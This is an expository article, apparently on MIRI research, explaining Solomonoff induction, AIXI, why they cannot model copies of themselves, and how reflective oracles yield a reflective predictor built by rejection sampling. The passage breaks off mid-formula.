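# Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

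## Why Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot model their equals

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for continuing a sequence of symbols from an unknown source. It considers every explanation that a computer program can express, assigns higher probability to shorter programs, and updates these probabilities as data come in. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the corresponding ideal of action. It is an agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either one, but theorists use them as definitions of perfect learning and perfect action.

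Solomonoff induction and AIXI use programs as their hypotheses, but the predictor and the agent can themselves do things that no program can, so neither can describe a world that contains a second Solomonoff predictor or a second AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) introduces reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI, which remove this limitation. The work was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The limitation is easiest to see from the standard theory, which rests on one short inequality.

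### Prediction by weighing programs

We assume the data is a string of bits. This loses no generality, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, since anything a computer can store is a string of bits. We call the bits seen so far the history. A hypothesis ν gives every finite string x a number ν(x), the probability that the data begins with x. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). The hypothesis "all ones" gives probability 1 to every string made only of ones and probability 0 to every other string.

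Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted sum of all the hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over every hypothesis ν.

Here K(ν), the description length of ν, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. Every hypothesis gets positive weight, but each extra bit halves it, so simpler hypotheses get more, in line with Ockham's razor. We can also define the same predictor, up to a constant factor, by feeding random coin flips as a program to a universal computer and letting ξ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x.

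The predictor forecasts the next bit by conditioning on the history x, so the probability it gives to a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, with each weighted by its prior weight times the probability it gave to x. Suppose "fair coin" has a 5-bit description and "all ones" a 10-bit one. Before any data, "fair coin" has 32 times the weight of "all ones". After five ones their weights are equal, and after fifteen "all ones" has 1,024 times the weight of "fair coin".

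A program may get stuck and stop producing output. Suppose a program prints a 1 and then, with probability 1/4, enters an endless loop without printing anything more. It gives the string 1 a probability of 1, but the strings 10 and 11 together only 3/4, because a quarter of the time there is no next bit. A probability assignment that can lose mass in this way as the string grows is called a semimeasure. A semimeasure ν assigns at most 1 to the empty string and satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every string x. In a probability measure, both conditions hold with equality.

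Solomonoff induction admits such defective hypotheses because it cannot restrict itself to the computable measures, which would be the natural class. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no procedure can list them all. A list would have to leave out the programs that get stuck, and no general method recognises those. Solomonoff induction therefore accepts every program. The resulting class is the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate from below with ever larger estimates but no known error at any stage.

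### The error bound

Every term in the sum for ξ is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. For each hypothesis μ and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property, called dominance, means that the predictor gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that μ gives it. The theory's guarantees hold because this fraction does not shrink as the string gets longer.

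If the source is a deterministic program μ that prints one infinite sequence, a predictor that always guesses the bit ξ makes more likely will make at most K(μ) mistakes. Each time it guesses wrong, ξ has given the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability ξ assigns to the whole history falls by at least half. That probability starts no higher than 1 and, by dominance, never drops below 2^(−K(μ)), so it can halve at most K(μ) times.

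For a random source, it is natural to bound the distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. Given the history, μₜ is the true probability that bit t is a 1, and ξₜ is the predictor's probability. The derivation has three steps.

1. By dominance, the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is never more than 2^(K(μ)). Its natural logarithm is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 on every string. So is the average of that logarithm over strings of length n drawn from μ, a quantity called the relative entropy of μ and ξ.
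2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per bit. The relative entropy over n bits is then the expected sum of n one-step relative entropies.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, puts each one-step relative entropy at 2(ξₜ − μₜ)² or more. Mass that ξ loses to stuck programs does no harm here. It only lowers the probability that ξ gives to a 0, which makes the relative entropy larger.

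Together, and with n going to infinity,

Σₜ E[2(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where E is the average over sequences drawn from the true source μ. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, extended it to any countable class of hypotheses with any positive weights. The right-hand side then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source.

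For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most 693. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02, so the expected number of such forecasts over an infinite future is below 34,700. Because the total is finite, its terms must go to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a sequence without randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The source does not have to be stationary or produce independent bits. Its behaviour can change any number of times, provided some program describes the changes.

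The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and Leike shows that the remaining error can shrink more slowly than any computable function. K also depends on the programming language, by a constant that may be large. The most important limitation here is that the theorem only covers sources in the class. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* points out that the larger the class, the weaker the assumption that the source belongs to it. When the class contains all programs, this assumption seems about as weak as possible, but it fails if the source is not a program.

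### AIXI

At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is now the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the history.

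The agent does not know its environment, so it uses a mixture, as the predictor does. AIXI's mixture ξ is the sum of all lower semicomputable environments ν, each with prior weight 2^(−K(ν)). As percepts arrive, weight shifts toward the environments that gave them higher probability, given the agent's actions.

Rewards go on forever, so a plain total could be infinite. AIXI discounts: a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now, for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best achievable value after a history h satisfies

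V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)·r + γ·V(hae)],

where a is an action, e a percept, r the reward in that percept, and hae the history extended by both. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum, and it may break ties in any way.

V appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula can be expanded step by step. To value an action, the agent averages over the percepts that may follow. It assumes that after each percept it will again take the best action, whose value it works out in the same way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this out as a chain that alternates between maximising over actions and summing over percepts. With two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead means 4^10 branches, a little over a million. AIXI takes the limit of unlimited look-ahead and evaluates every branch under all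 environments at once.

Planning this way handles exploration to some extent. If an untried action might reveal a better environment, the tree contains the branches in which it does, and the agent counts the later rewards. However, the agent cannot give weight to an environment that is missing from the sum.

### Why the predictor's forecasts lie outside its hypotheses

Suppose first that the predictor is an ordinary program Q that can compute its forecasts to any requested precision. A second program can then run Q on the history, estimate which bit Q makes less likely, and print that bit. Leike gives this construction and credits it to Shane Legg. If the second program computes Q's forecasts to within 0.1, then Q gives each printed bit a probability of at most 0.6, and gives the first n bits together at most 0.6^n. The second program is itself a hypothesis of fixed length, and it gives those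 bits probability 1. To dominate it, Q would have to give the bits at least some fixed positive fraction of that probability for every n, but 0.6^n falls toward zero as n grows. So a predictor that dominates all programs cannot itself be such a program.

Widening the class to semimeasures means that ξ belongs to its own class, since ξ is itself lower semicomputable, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) recall in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. But this does not make ξ's forecasts computable. A forecast is a ratio, ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and a program can only approximate the numerator and denominator from below. As both estimates increase, the ratio may rise or fall, and the program can never determine how close it is to the true value. The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses converge to them, but at no known rate. A hypothesis that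 has to produce its next bit at a definite moment therefore cannot compute the forecast first.

Suppose a sequence always continues with the bit that ξ makes less likely. Each step at least halves the value of ξ on the sequence, so that value tends to zero. If any hypothesis in the class kept the sequence's probability above a positive constant, dominance would keep ξ above a positive constant too, so every hypothesis must assign the sequence probabilities that tend to zero. Solomonoff induction therefore has no hypothesis for a world in which someone reads the predictor's forecasts and acts against them, even though such a world is easy to describe in English.

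To forecast the next bit, the predictor has to compute what each hypothesis would print, but some hypotheses are programs that get stuck and never print anything. If the predictor waits for them, it never makes a forecast, and if it stops waiting after a set time, it may discard a program that was merely slow. No ordinary program can, in general, distinguish a stuck program from a slow one.

A halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever halts, would let the predictor compute its forecasts to any precision. But the oracle only works for ordinary programs, and the predictor is now a program with a halting oracle. Modeling a world that contains such a predictor therefore requires hypotheses with halting oracles too. Some of those hypotheses get stuck, and the predictor needs a second, stronger oracle to determine which. Kusum states the general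 result that no program with a given deterministic oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for programs with that oracle. The next oracle up, which solves the halting problem for those programs, makes the forecasts computable. But it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, so the best predictor for the larger class requires a still stronger oracle, and so on without end.

Fallenstein and colleagues consider a weaker oracle. The predictor can work without knowing whether a program halts, as long as it always gets an answer in finite time. The oracle would therefore return the program's output bit if there is one, and either bit if the program gets stuck. It would also accept programs that call the oracle itself, so there would be no need for a hierarchy of stronger oracles.

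No such oracle exists, because a program could ask it for the program's own output and then print the opposite bit. The oracle may return anything for a program that never halts, but this program always halts because the oracle always answers. The oracle must therefore return the program's actual output, which is impossible because the program prints the opposite of whatever the oracle returns.

### Two AIXIs in one world

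The gap in computability between AIXI and its hypotheses is wider than the gap for the Solomonoff predictor. AIXI's mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, but its policy is not even limit-computable, because choosing an action requires comparing two values while the estimates of both are still changing. As Wyeth and Hutter describe the mismatch, AIXI plans with a belief about environments, but the actions in its data come from a process that is harder to compute than anything in that belief.

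This limitation hardly matters for a single agent in a computable world, because the agent can predict its percepts without predicting itself. It matters when two AIXIs interact, for example by repeatedly playing matching pennies. In each round, both agents show heads or tails; the first gets a reward if the coins match, and the second gets one if they differ. For the first agent, the environment consists of the rules and the second agent's policy. To give the correct probability of the next percept after every possible history, a hypothesis would have to determine what an AIXI does after every possible history, and no lower semicomputable environment does so. The true environment is therefore absent from the mixture, which is equivalent to having weight zero. Conditioning only multiplies weights, so this weight stays at zero however long the agents play.

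The agents therefore don't meet the condition that game theorists call a grain of truth, which is that each agent's prior gives positive weight to what the other agents actually do. Meulemans and colleagues point out that without it, the convergence theorem for the agent's predictions no longer applies. Neither does a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could gain much by changing only its own policy.

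This removes a guarantee, but it does not prove that two AIXIs always mispredict each other. If the second agent happened to show heads forever, the hypothesis "heads forever" would predict it very well, even though it misdescribes what the agent would have done after other histories. Leike gives a similar example for sequences, in which a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. Solomonoff's class contains no correct hypothesis for this coin, yet the predictor does well because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one. These are lucky cases, and there is little reason to expect such luck in matching pennies, where a player who becomes easy to predict can be exploited.

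Adding the missing hypothesis to one agent's class can leave another agent's class incomplete. Meulemans and colleagues work through the case of two players. Suppose the second agent's policy is added to the first agent's class with some positive weight. This changes the first agent's mixture, and so in general its best policy. The second agent's class did not contain that new policy, so it has to grow as well. That changes the second agent's mixture and best policy, so the policy added at the start is out of date. A class that already contains the agents defined in terms of it would end this cycle.

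Such classes are hard to find, even for the simpler task of prediction. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* sorts semimeasures and measures into seven classes by how hard they are to compute, and examines for each pair whether one class has a member that dominates everything in the other. The 49 questions reduce to four basic ones, and in two of those no dominating member exists. The class used for Solomonoff induction does contain a dominating member, ξ, but it excludes the worlds that use ξ's forecasts.

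Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor therefore want a predictor that dominates a class of hypotheses and also belongs to it, with forecasts that the other hypotheses can query freely. The error bound requires only dominance, so it would still hold, and it would cover worlds that contain the predictor. An agent built on the same class could have hypotheses about its equals. To get around the contrary program, they drop the earlier argument's assumption that an oracle always answers a given question with the same bit. A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities, and it may answer at random in borderline cases.

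## Reflective oracles and the hypotheses they make available

A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs a 1 with probability above or below a given number. The program may flip coins and call the same oracle. According to Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein developed the idea from earlier work by Paul Christiano. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) applied it to game theory, where it let them treat players as ordinary programs within the world.

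### The query and the two conditions

A program T takes a history x as input and either outputs one bit, its prediction of the next bit in the sequence, or never outputs anything. T may flip coins and receive random answers from the oracle, so its output can be random. T(1 | x) is the probability that T outputs 1 after the history x, and T(0 | x) is the probability that it outputs 0. These add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability that T never outputs anything.

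A query consists of a program T, a history x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle O replies with 1, meaning roughly "above p", or with 0, meaning roughly "below p". It may reply at random, so O(T, x, p) stands for the probability that the reply is 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

1. If T(1 | x) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
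2. If T(0 | x) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

Suppose T always halts and outputs a 1 with probability 0.7. At the threshold 0.6, the first condition applies and the oracle must answer 1. At 0.8, the second applies, because T outputs a 0 with probability 0.3, which is more than 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the oracle must answer 0. At 0.7, neither applies, so the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call uses fresh randomness, even when a program repeats a query.

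The conditions are circular because T(1 | x) is the probability that T outputs a 1 when it runs with O itself, so changing O's answers may change the probabilities they must match. The conditions specify when a complete set of answers is consistent, but they give no procedure for finding a consistent set.

### The program that does the opposite

The obvious threat to consistency is the contrary program that ruled out the earlier kind of oracle. Let T be a program that submits the query (T, empty history, 1/2), which asks whether T is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Such a program exists because Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own text.

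If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a.

- If a is below 1/2, T outputs a 1 with probability above 1/2. The first condition then requires the answer 1 with certainty, so a would have to be 1.
- If a is above 1/2, T outputs a 0 with probability above 1/2. The second condition then requires the answer 0 with certainty, so a would have to be 0.

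Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a = 1/2. T then outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability, which puts its probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold, so neither condition restricts the oracle's answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with probability exactly 1/2.

The oracle sometimes has to use a biased coin. If the contrary program asks about the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

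In other cases more than one value of a satisfies the conditions. If a program queries the oracle about itself at the threshold 1/2 and outputs the answer, a can be 0, 1/2 or 1. So there can be more than one reflective oracle, and two of them can give different answers about a program that always halts.

### Existence, and the difference from a halting oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single set of answers can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, even though the programs can refer to one another in any pattern. Their proof gives no way to construct such a set. Leike and colleagues then found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce successive guesses that converge to each probability O(T, x, p).

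The obvious way to use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem fails. Suppose program A runs program B and outputs 1 if B halts. If B halts, the oracle must answer 1 when queried about A at the threshold 1/2. If B never halts, A runs forever without output and the oracle may also answer 1, so an answer of 1 does not show that B halts.

Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use a limit-computable reflective oracle to decide halting. If a program could, it could also calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any precision instead of sampling an answer. A contrary program could then calculate the answer to the query about itself and do the opposite with certainty. The contradiction would return because the oracle's randomness would no longer affect the program's output.

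### Completing a program that may get stuck

Solomonoff's predictor cannot compute its forecasts because some of its hypotheses never produce a next bit. A reflective oracle assigns the missing probability in these hypotheses to definite outputs.

Suppose that after some history a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and gets stuck with probability 0.2. The first condition requires the oracle to answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3, and the second requires it to answer 0 at every threshold above 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.5, neither condition determines the answer.

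In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) require the oracle to have one switching point q in this gap. The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every one above it, and it may randomise only at q. They call such an oracle a step reflective oracle.

The completed program outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.42, the oracle has in effect split the 0.2 probability that the program gets stuck, adding 0.12 to the probability of a 1 and 0.08 to the probability of a 0. Neither output becomes less likely than it was before.

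Any program with access to the oracle can find q by binary search. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly asks about the midpoint:

| Threshold in the query | Answer | Interval that contains q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 1 | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

Each answer halves the interval, so twenty queries locate q to within one part in a million. If a midpoint equals q, the answer may be random, but q is then an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it. A program with access to O can therefore compute the completed probabilities to any chosen precision, which means they are estimable with access to O. The search passes the text of T to the oracle but never runs T, so it finishes even if T runs forever.

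A program can also draw a bit from the completion without first computing q, using a procedure that Fallenstein and colleagues describe in their work on reflective Solomonoff induction. The program asks the oracle about the threshold 0.5 and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program outputs the oracle's answer and halts; otherwise it moves to the next midpoint of the binary search and repeats. The successive answers are the binary digits of q (for q = 0.42 they begin 0, 1, 1, 0, 1). The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly q. It halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

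For every program that may get stuck, another program with access to the same oracle produces outputs with the completed probabilities and practically never gets stuck. Completing the new program's probabilities changes nothing, because no probability is missing.

### Two definitions of the gap

Leike and colleagues' 2016 definition consists of only the two numbered conditions. It lets the oracle give either answer, or randomize between them, for any query in the gap. In the example, the oracle could answer every query from 0.3 to 0.5 by flipping a fair coin.

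One run of the binary search might then end near 0.31 and another near 0.46, depending on the coin flips. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability as the average end point over all runs, which is about 0.44 for the fair-coin oracle. This average is a definite number between 0.3 and 0.5, and a program can still draw bits with that probability.

The looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that a limit-computable oracle exists, but it only covers programs that output bits and is hard to extend to larger sets of symbols. With three possible outputs, the completed probabilities must sum to 1, and separate answers about each symbol could easily violate this. Wyeth and colleagues' definition therefore requires one switching point per symbol for each program and history. Each switching point must be at least the probability that the program outputs that symbol, and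 the switching points must sum to 1. They also prove that a limit-computable oracle exists under this stricter definition.

The definitions agree on programs that halt with probability 1, where there is no gap. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's original queries covered only these programs. The step definition is more convenient for stating results about AIXI, whose percepts and actions are not single bits, and it makes the rest of the theory easier to follow.

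### The class of sequence measures

For a fixed reflective oracle O, every program T yields a hypothesis about the whole sequence. After each history, the completion of T gives a probability for the next bit, and the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. If the completed probability of a 1 is 0.42 at the start and 0.5 after a first 1, the string 11 has probability 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. The completed probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 after every history, so the hypothesis is a proper measure and no probability is lost as the string grows.

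The reflective class consists of all the measures that arise in this way from programs with access to O. Its hypotheses produce one bit at a time from a given history, whereas a hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory can be a program that prints one long string. The one-bit form suits the oracle because a single query then concerns a forecast, the probability of the next bit given the past.

A program in the class may query O about any other program, so a hypothesis can obtain another hypothesis's forecasts and base its own output on them. Binary search gives these forecasts in finite time, to any precision required. Every program that queries O about T finds the same switching point, because O is fixed.

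The completion depends on the program's text as well as its behaviour. Two different programs that always get stuck behave identically, yet O may complete one into a fair coin and the other into "all ones".

### Environments, policies and typed oracles

An environment program has to output a percept instead of a bit, and a policy program has to output an action. The environment program conditions on the agent's actions but assigns them no probabilities.

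Leike and colleagues reduce environments to the binary case by writing each percept as a string of bits. The environment program receives the history, the latest action and the bits of the percept so far, and outputs the next bit. The probability of a percept is the product of the completed probabilities of its bits.

The code for percepts should be chosen so that every sequence of bits leads to a percept. If three percepts are written as 00, 01 and 10, the oracle could assign some of a stuck program's probability to 11, which isn't a percept. The codes 0, 10 and 11 avoid this problem.

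Wyeth and colleagues instead let the oracle handle actions and percepts directly. A query to their typed oracle also includes a symbol, and the question is whether the probability that T outputs this symbol after the history x is above or below p. The symbol is either an action or a percept, which determines the kind of output the query is about. The switching points must sum to 1 over all actions, and separately over all percepts.

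Suppose the only actions are left and right, and a program outputs "left" with probability 0.6, some percept e with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. Treated as a policy, the program has 0.4 of its probability missing, because an output of the wrong type counts as no output. The oracle divides this 0.4 between left and right, so the completed policy never outputs a percept. Treated as an environment, the same program has 0.9 missing, which the oracle divides among the percepts, so no actions are output.

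The typed oracle keeps its answers about actions and percepts consistent by treating both kinds of query as one system of conditions. Using a separate oracle for each would be less simple, because an environment that contains another agent makes queries about that agent's policy, and the policy makes queries about environments. Each oracle would have to answer queries about programs that call the other, so their answers would have to be consistent from the start.

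With a typed oracle O, the reflective class of environments contains the completion of every program treated as an environment, and the reflective class of policies contains the completion of every program treated as a policy. The environment class includes games of matching pennies against any opponent in the policy class. The program for such a game draws the opponent's move from the opponent's completed policy, compares the coins and outputs the reward.

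### Why a program can list the class

No program can list exactly the computable measures, because it would have to leave out the programs that get stuck. With completion, every program defines a measure in the reflective class, so an ordinary program can list the class by printing the text of every possible program. Some measures appear many times, but none is missing. Only computing the probabilities requires the oracle, and the same binary search works for every entry.

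Solomonoff's class also has a list that includes every program, but its entries are semimeasures that can only be approximated from below. A list whose entries can all be computed to any precision normally leads to a contradiction. If there were such a list of all the computable measures, a new program could look up the nth measure at step n, estimate its forecast for the next bit and print the less likely bit. This program would define a computable measure that differs from every measure on the list.

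With a reflective oracle, the corresponding program queries the oracle at step n about whether the nth program is more likely to output a 1 or a 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. This program is also on the list, say in place 500, so at step 500 it queries the oracle about itself. The query has the same form as the one about the contrary program, so the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the program outputs each bit with probability 1/2. This matches its own entry on the list, so there is no contradiction.

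A deterministic oracle, however powerful, has no such way out, hence the endless hierarchy of oracles that Kusum describes.

### How large the class is

The reflective class contains every estimable measure, whichever reflective oracle is used. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by giving a program for each estimable measure ν. After a history x, the program estimates ν(x1)/ν(x) and outputs a 1 with that probability. It halts with probability 1 if x has positive probability under ν, so the oracle has nothing to complete. If x has probability zero, the program may not halt and the oracle may complete it in any way, but this does not affect the measure because every continuation of x also has probability zero.

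The class contains every estimable measure and at least one measure that is not estimable, the reflective predictor. The reflective predictor dominates every measure in the class, and therefore every estimable measure. Legg's argument about predictors that are ordinary programs shows that no estimable measure can dominate all estimable measures.

If O is limit-computable, the class also has an upper bound. A program can replace the calls to O with successive approximations of O's answers, and the results converge to the completed probabilities. Every member of the class therefore has limit-computable conditional probabilities. For such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues place the class between the estimable measures and the measures with limit-computable conditionals.

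The reflective class does not contain every limit-computable measure. Consider the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. This sequence is limit-computable because a program can guess 0 for each bit, run the nth program, and change the guess to 1 if it halts. If the reflective class contained a measure that gave this sequence probability 1, a program could use the completed probabilities to recover the sequence and decide halting. Leike and colleagues' argument rules this out for a limit-computable O.

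Theorists prefer a limit-computable oracle because of these bounds, although the definition does not require one. With such an oracle, ordinary programs can approximate everything in the class in the same sense that they can approximate Solomonoff's forecasts.

### How the class depends on the oracle

Wyeth and colleagues show that, without the restriction to limit-computable oracles, for any measure some reflective oracle places it in the class. A program that gets stuck after every history and never calls the oracle puts no restriction on the answers to queries about it, so one can choose its switching points to match the desired measure. The existence theorem in *Reflective Oracles* allows these answers to be set in advance and guarantees consistent answers to all the remaining queries.

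The desired measure could be a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, or the sequence of halting programs just described. In the second case, the reflective oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs because its answers about a stuck program encode the solution. This oracle is therefore not limit-computable.

No single oracle makes every measure available. Each reflective class is countable because there are only countably many programs, but there are uncountably many measures. Every estimable measure belongs to the reflective class of every oracle O. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measure does.

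Standard Solomonoff induction also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, the programming language that determines the description lengths. Switching machines leaves the class of hypotheses unchanged and alters each description length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A 500-bit translator adds at most about 347 to the bound on the predictor's total error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, contrast this with AIXI, for which no such theorem is known, and describe choices of machine that make AIXI behave very badly.

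The reflective theory still depends on the choice of universal machine, and it also depends on the choice of reflective oracle O, which can change the hypothesis class. For estimable sources, the choice of O is fairly harmless. The program that Wyeth and colleagues construct for an estimable measure works with every reflective oracle, so the measure has a description of that length whatever O is. A particular oracle can only shorten the description, by completing some shorter program into that measure.

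Sources that call the oracle, however, can behave differently under different reflective oracles. The program that asks the oracle about itself and copies the answer prints a 1 with certainty under one reflective oracle, a 0 with certainty under another, and a random bit under a third. A source in the class for one oracle may be missing from the class for another, in which case the predictor's error bound no longer applies, rather than just growing by a constant. Worlds that contain other reflective predictors or agents call the oracle, so any guarantee about them has to specify the oracle that the predictor and the world share.

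## How the reflective Solomonoff predictor is built

The reflective predictor has to dominate the reflective class and also belong to it. Any sum of the class's measures with positive weights dominates each of them, but membership is harder to achieve because it requires a program that takes a history x, may call the oracle O, and outputs the next bit with suitable probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues set the same goal for the universal predictor in their theory.

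Fallenstein worked out the early versions of such a program in a series of forum posts, as jessicata (2015) recounts in *Forum Digest*. These versions start from the form of Solomonoff's predictor that draws a program at random and copies its output, with each extra bit of length halving a program's chance of being drawn. One problem is that the program may get stuck. Another is that a predictor that has already seen some data should no longer draw programs by their prior weights.

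### A sampler that halts with every oracle

Fallenstein's first oracle was more limited than the one in the previous section. It gave useful answers only about programs that halt with probability 1 whichever oracle they run with, and it answered 0 to every query about any other program. The sampler therefore had to meet this condition too, because otherwise no program could use this oracle to find the sampler's probabilities.

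Fallenstein used the coin-flipping binary search from the previous section to keep a drawn program from looping. Each round ends the search with probability 1/2 whatever the oracle answers, so the search halts with probability 1. With a reflective oracle, it outputs a bit with the same probabilities as the drawn program. For each bit after the first, the sampler queries the oracle about a helper program. The helper reruns the drawn program from the start until its output matches the bits already printed, then returns the next bit.

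Some programs are not sensible hypotheses even when protected. The first oracle answers 0 to all queries about a program that may get stuck, so the protected version would print only zeros from some point on. Fallenstein excluded such programs with a test that takes one oracle call. A program is valid if, with every oracle, it prints an endless string with probability 1. The test uses another helper, which picks a whole number n at random (any n is possible), runs the drawn program until it has printed n bits, and then outputs 1. If the drawn program is valid, the helper always outputs 1, so the oracle must answer 1 at the threshold 0. If it is not valid, the helper may run forever without outputting anything, so the oracle answers 0.

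For ordinary programs, this solves the halting problem. Validity depends on what a program does with every possible oracle, which avoids the usual contradiction. Suppose a program tests its own validity and gets stuck if the answer is 1. It would get stuck with some possible oracles, so it is not valid. The real oracle correctly answers 0, even though the program then goes on printing.

Fallenstein's sampler draws one program and tests it. If the program passes, the sampler prints a 1 and then the protected program's output. If the program fails, the sampler prints zeros forever. It doesn't draw again after a failure because, with a bad oracle, every draw might fail and the sampler would keep drawing forever. The predictor discards the failures by conditioning on the leading 1. For example, if 40 per cent of all draws pass, and 10 per cent of all draws produce a 1 followed by a 0, the predicted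 probability that the data begins with a 0 is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

This gave a predictor that other programs could query. However, its hypotheses excluded programs that print forever with the real oracle but could stop printing with a different one.

### Moving the repair into the oracle

*Multibit reflective oracles* introduced an oracle that answers queries about all programs and completes the ones that get stuck. With this oracle, the sampler can simply draw any program and run it, so it no longer needs the test, the protection or the leading 1. If the program gets stuck, the sampler does too, and the oracle assigns the missing probability to definite continuations. For every program T, the completed sampler still gives each string x at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that T prints x.

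Queries to this oracle are about whole strings, such as whether a program's output begins with 0111 with probability above p. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* then explained that queries about single bits suffice if the hypotheses have the one-bit form used in the reflective class. The idea came from work on extending the predictor to an agent, whose environment also takes the history as input.

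With one-bit hypotheses, the predictor has to draw programs by their posterior weights, which take the history x into account. A sampler that prints a whole string draws a program once and keeps it, but a predictor that takes x as input draws a new one at every call. If it used the prior weights each time, "fair coin" would still have 32 times the weight of "all ones" after fifteen ones in a row.

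### Rejection sampling

Fallenstein and colleagues draw programs with their posterior weights by a method called rejection sampling. After a history x, their predictor works as follows.

1. Draw a program with its prior probability and protect it from looping.
2. Accept the program with the probability that it produces x. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run the accepted program on x and output its bit.

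The protected program draws its bits from the completion ν of the original program. The predictor can carry out step 2 without calculating ν(x). It runs the protected program on the empty history, then on the first bit of x, then on the first two bits, and so on. It rejects the program as soon as the program outputs a bit that differs from the next bit of x. The program passes with probability exactly ν(x).

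Suppose there are only two programs, A and B, with equal weights, and they give the history probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

| Program | Chance of being drawn | Chance of acceptance once drawn | Chance of both | Share of all acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Half of all rounds end in acceptance, so the predictor needs two rounds on average. The accepted program is A with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This equals A's posterior under Bayes' rule, which is A's prior weight times the probability it gave to the history, divided by the sum of these products for both programs. If A assigns probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1 and B assigns 0.3, the predictor outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

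With any number of programs, a round ends in the acceptance of ν with probability w(ν) · ν(x), where w(ν) is the prior weight. The predictor therefore outputs a 1 with probability

Σ w(ν) · ν(x1) / Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

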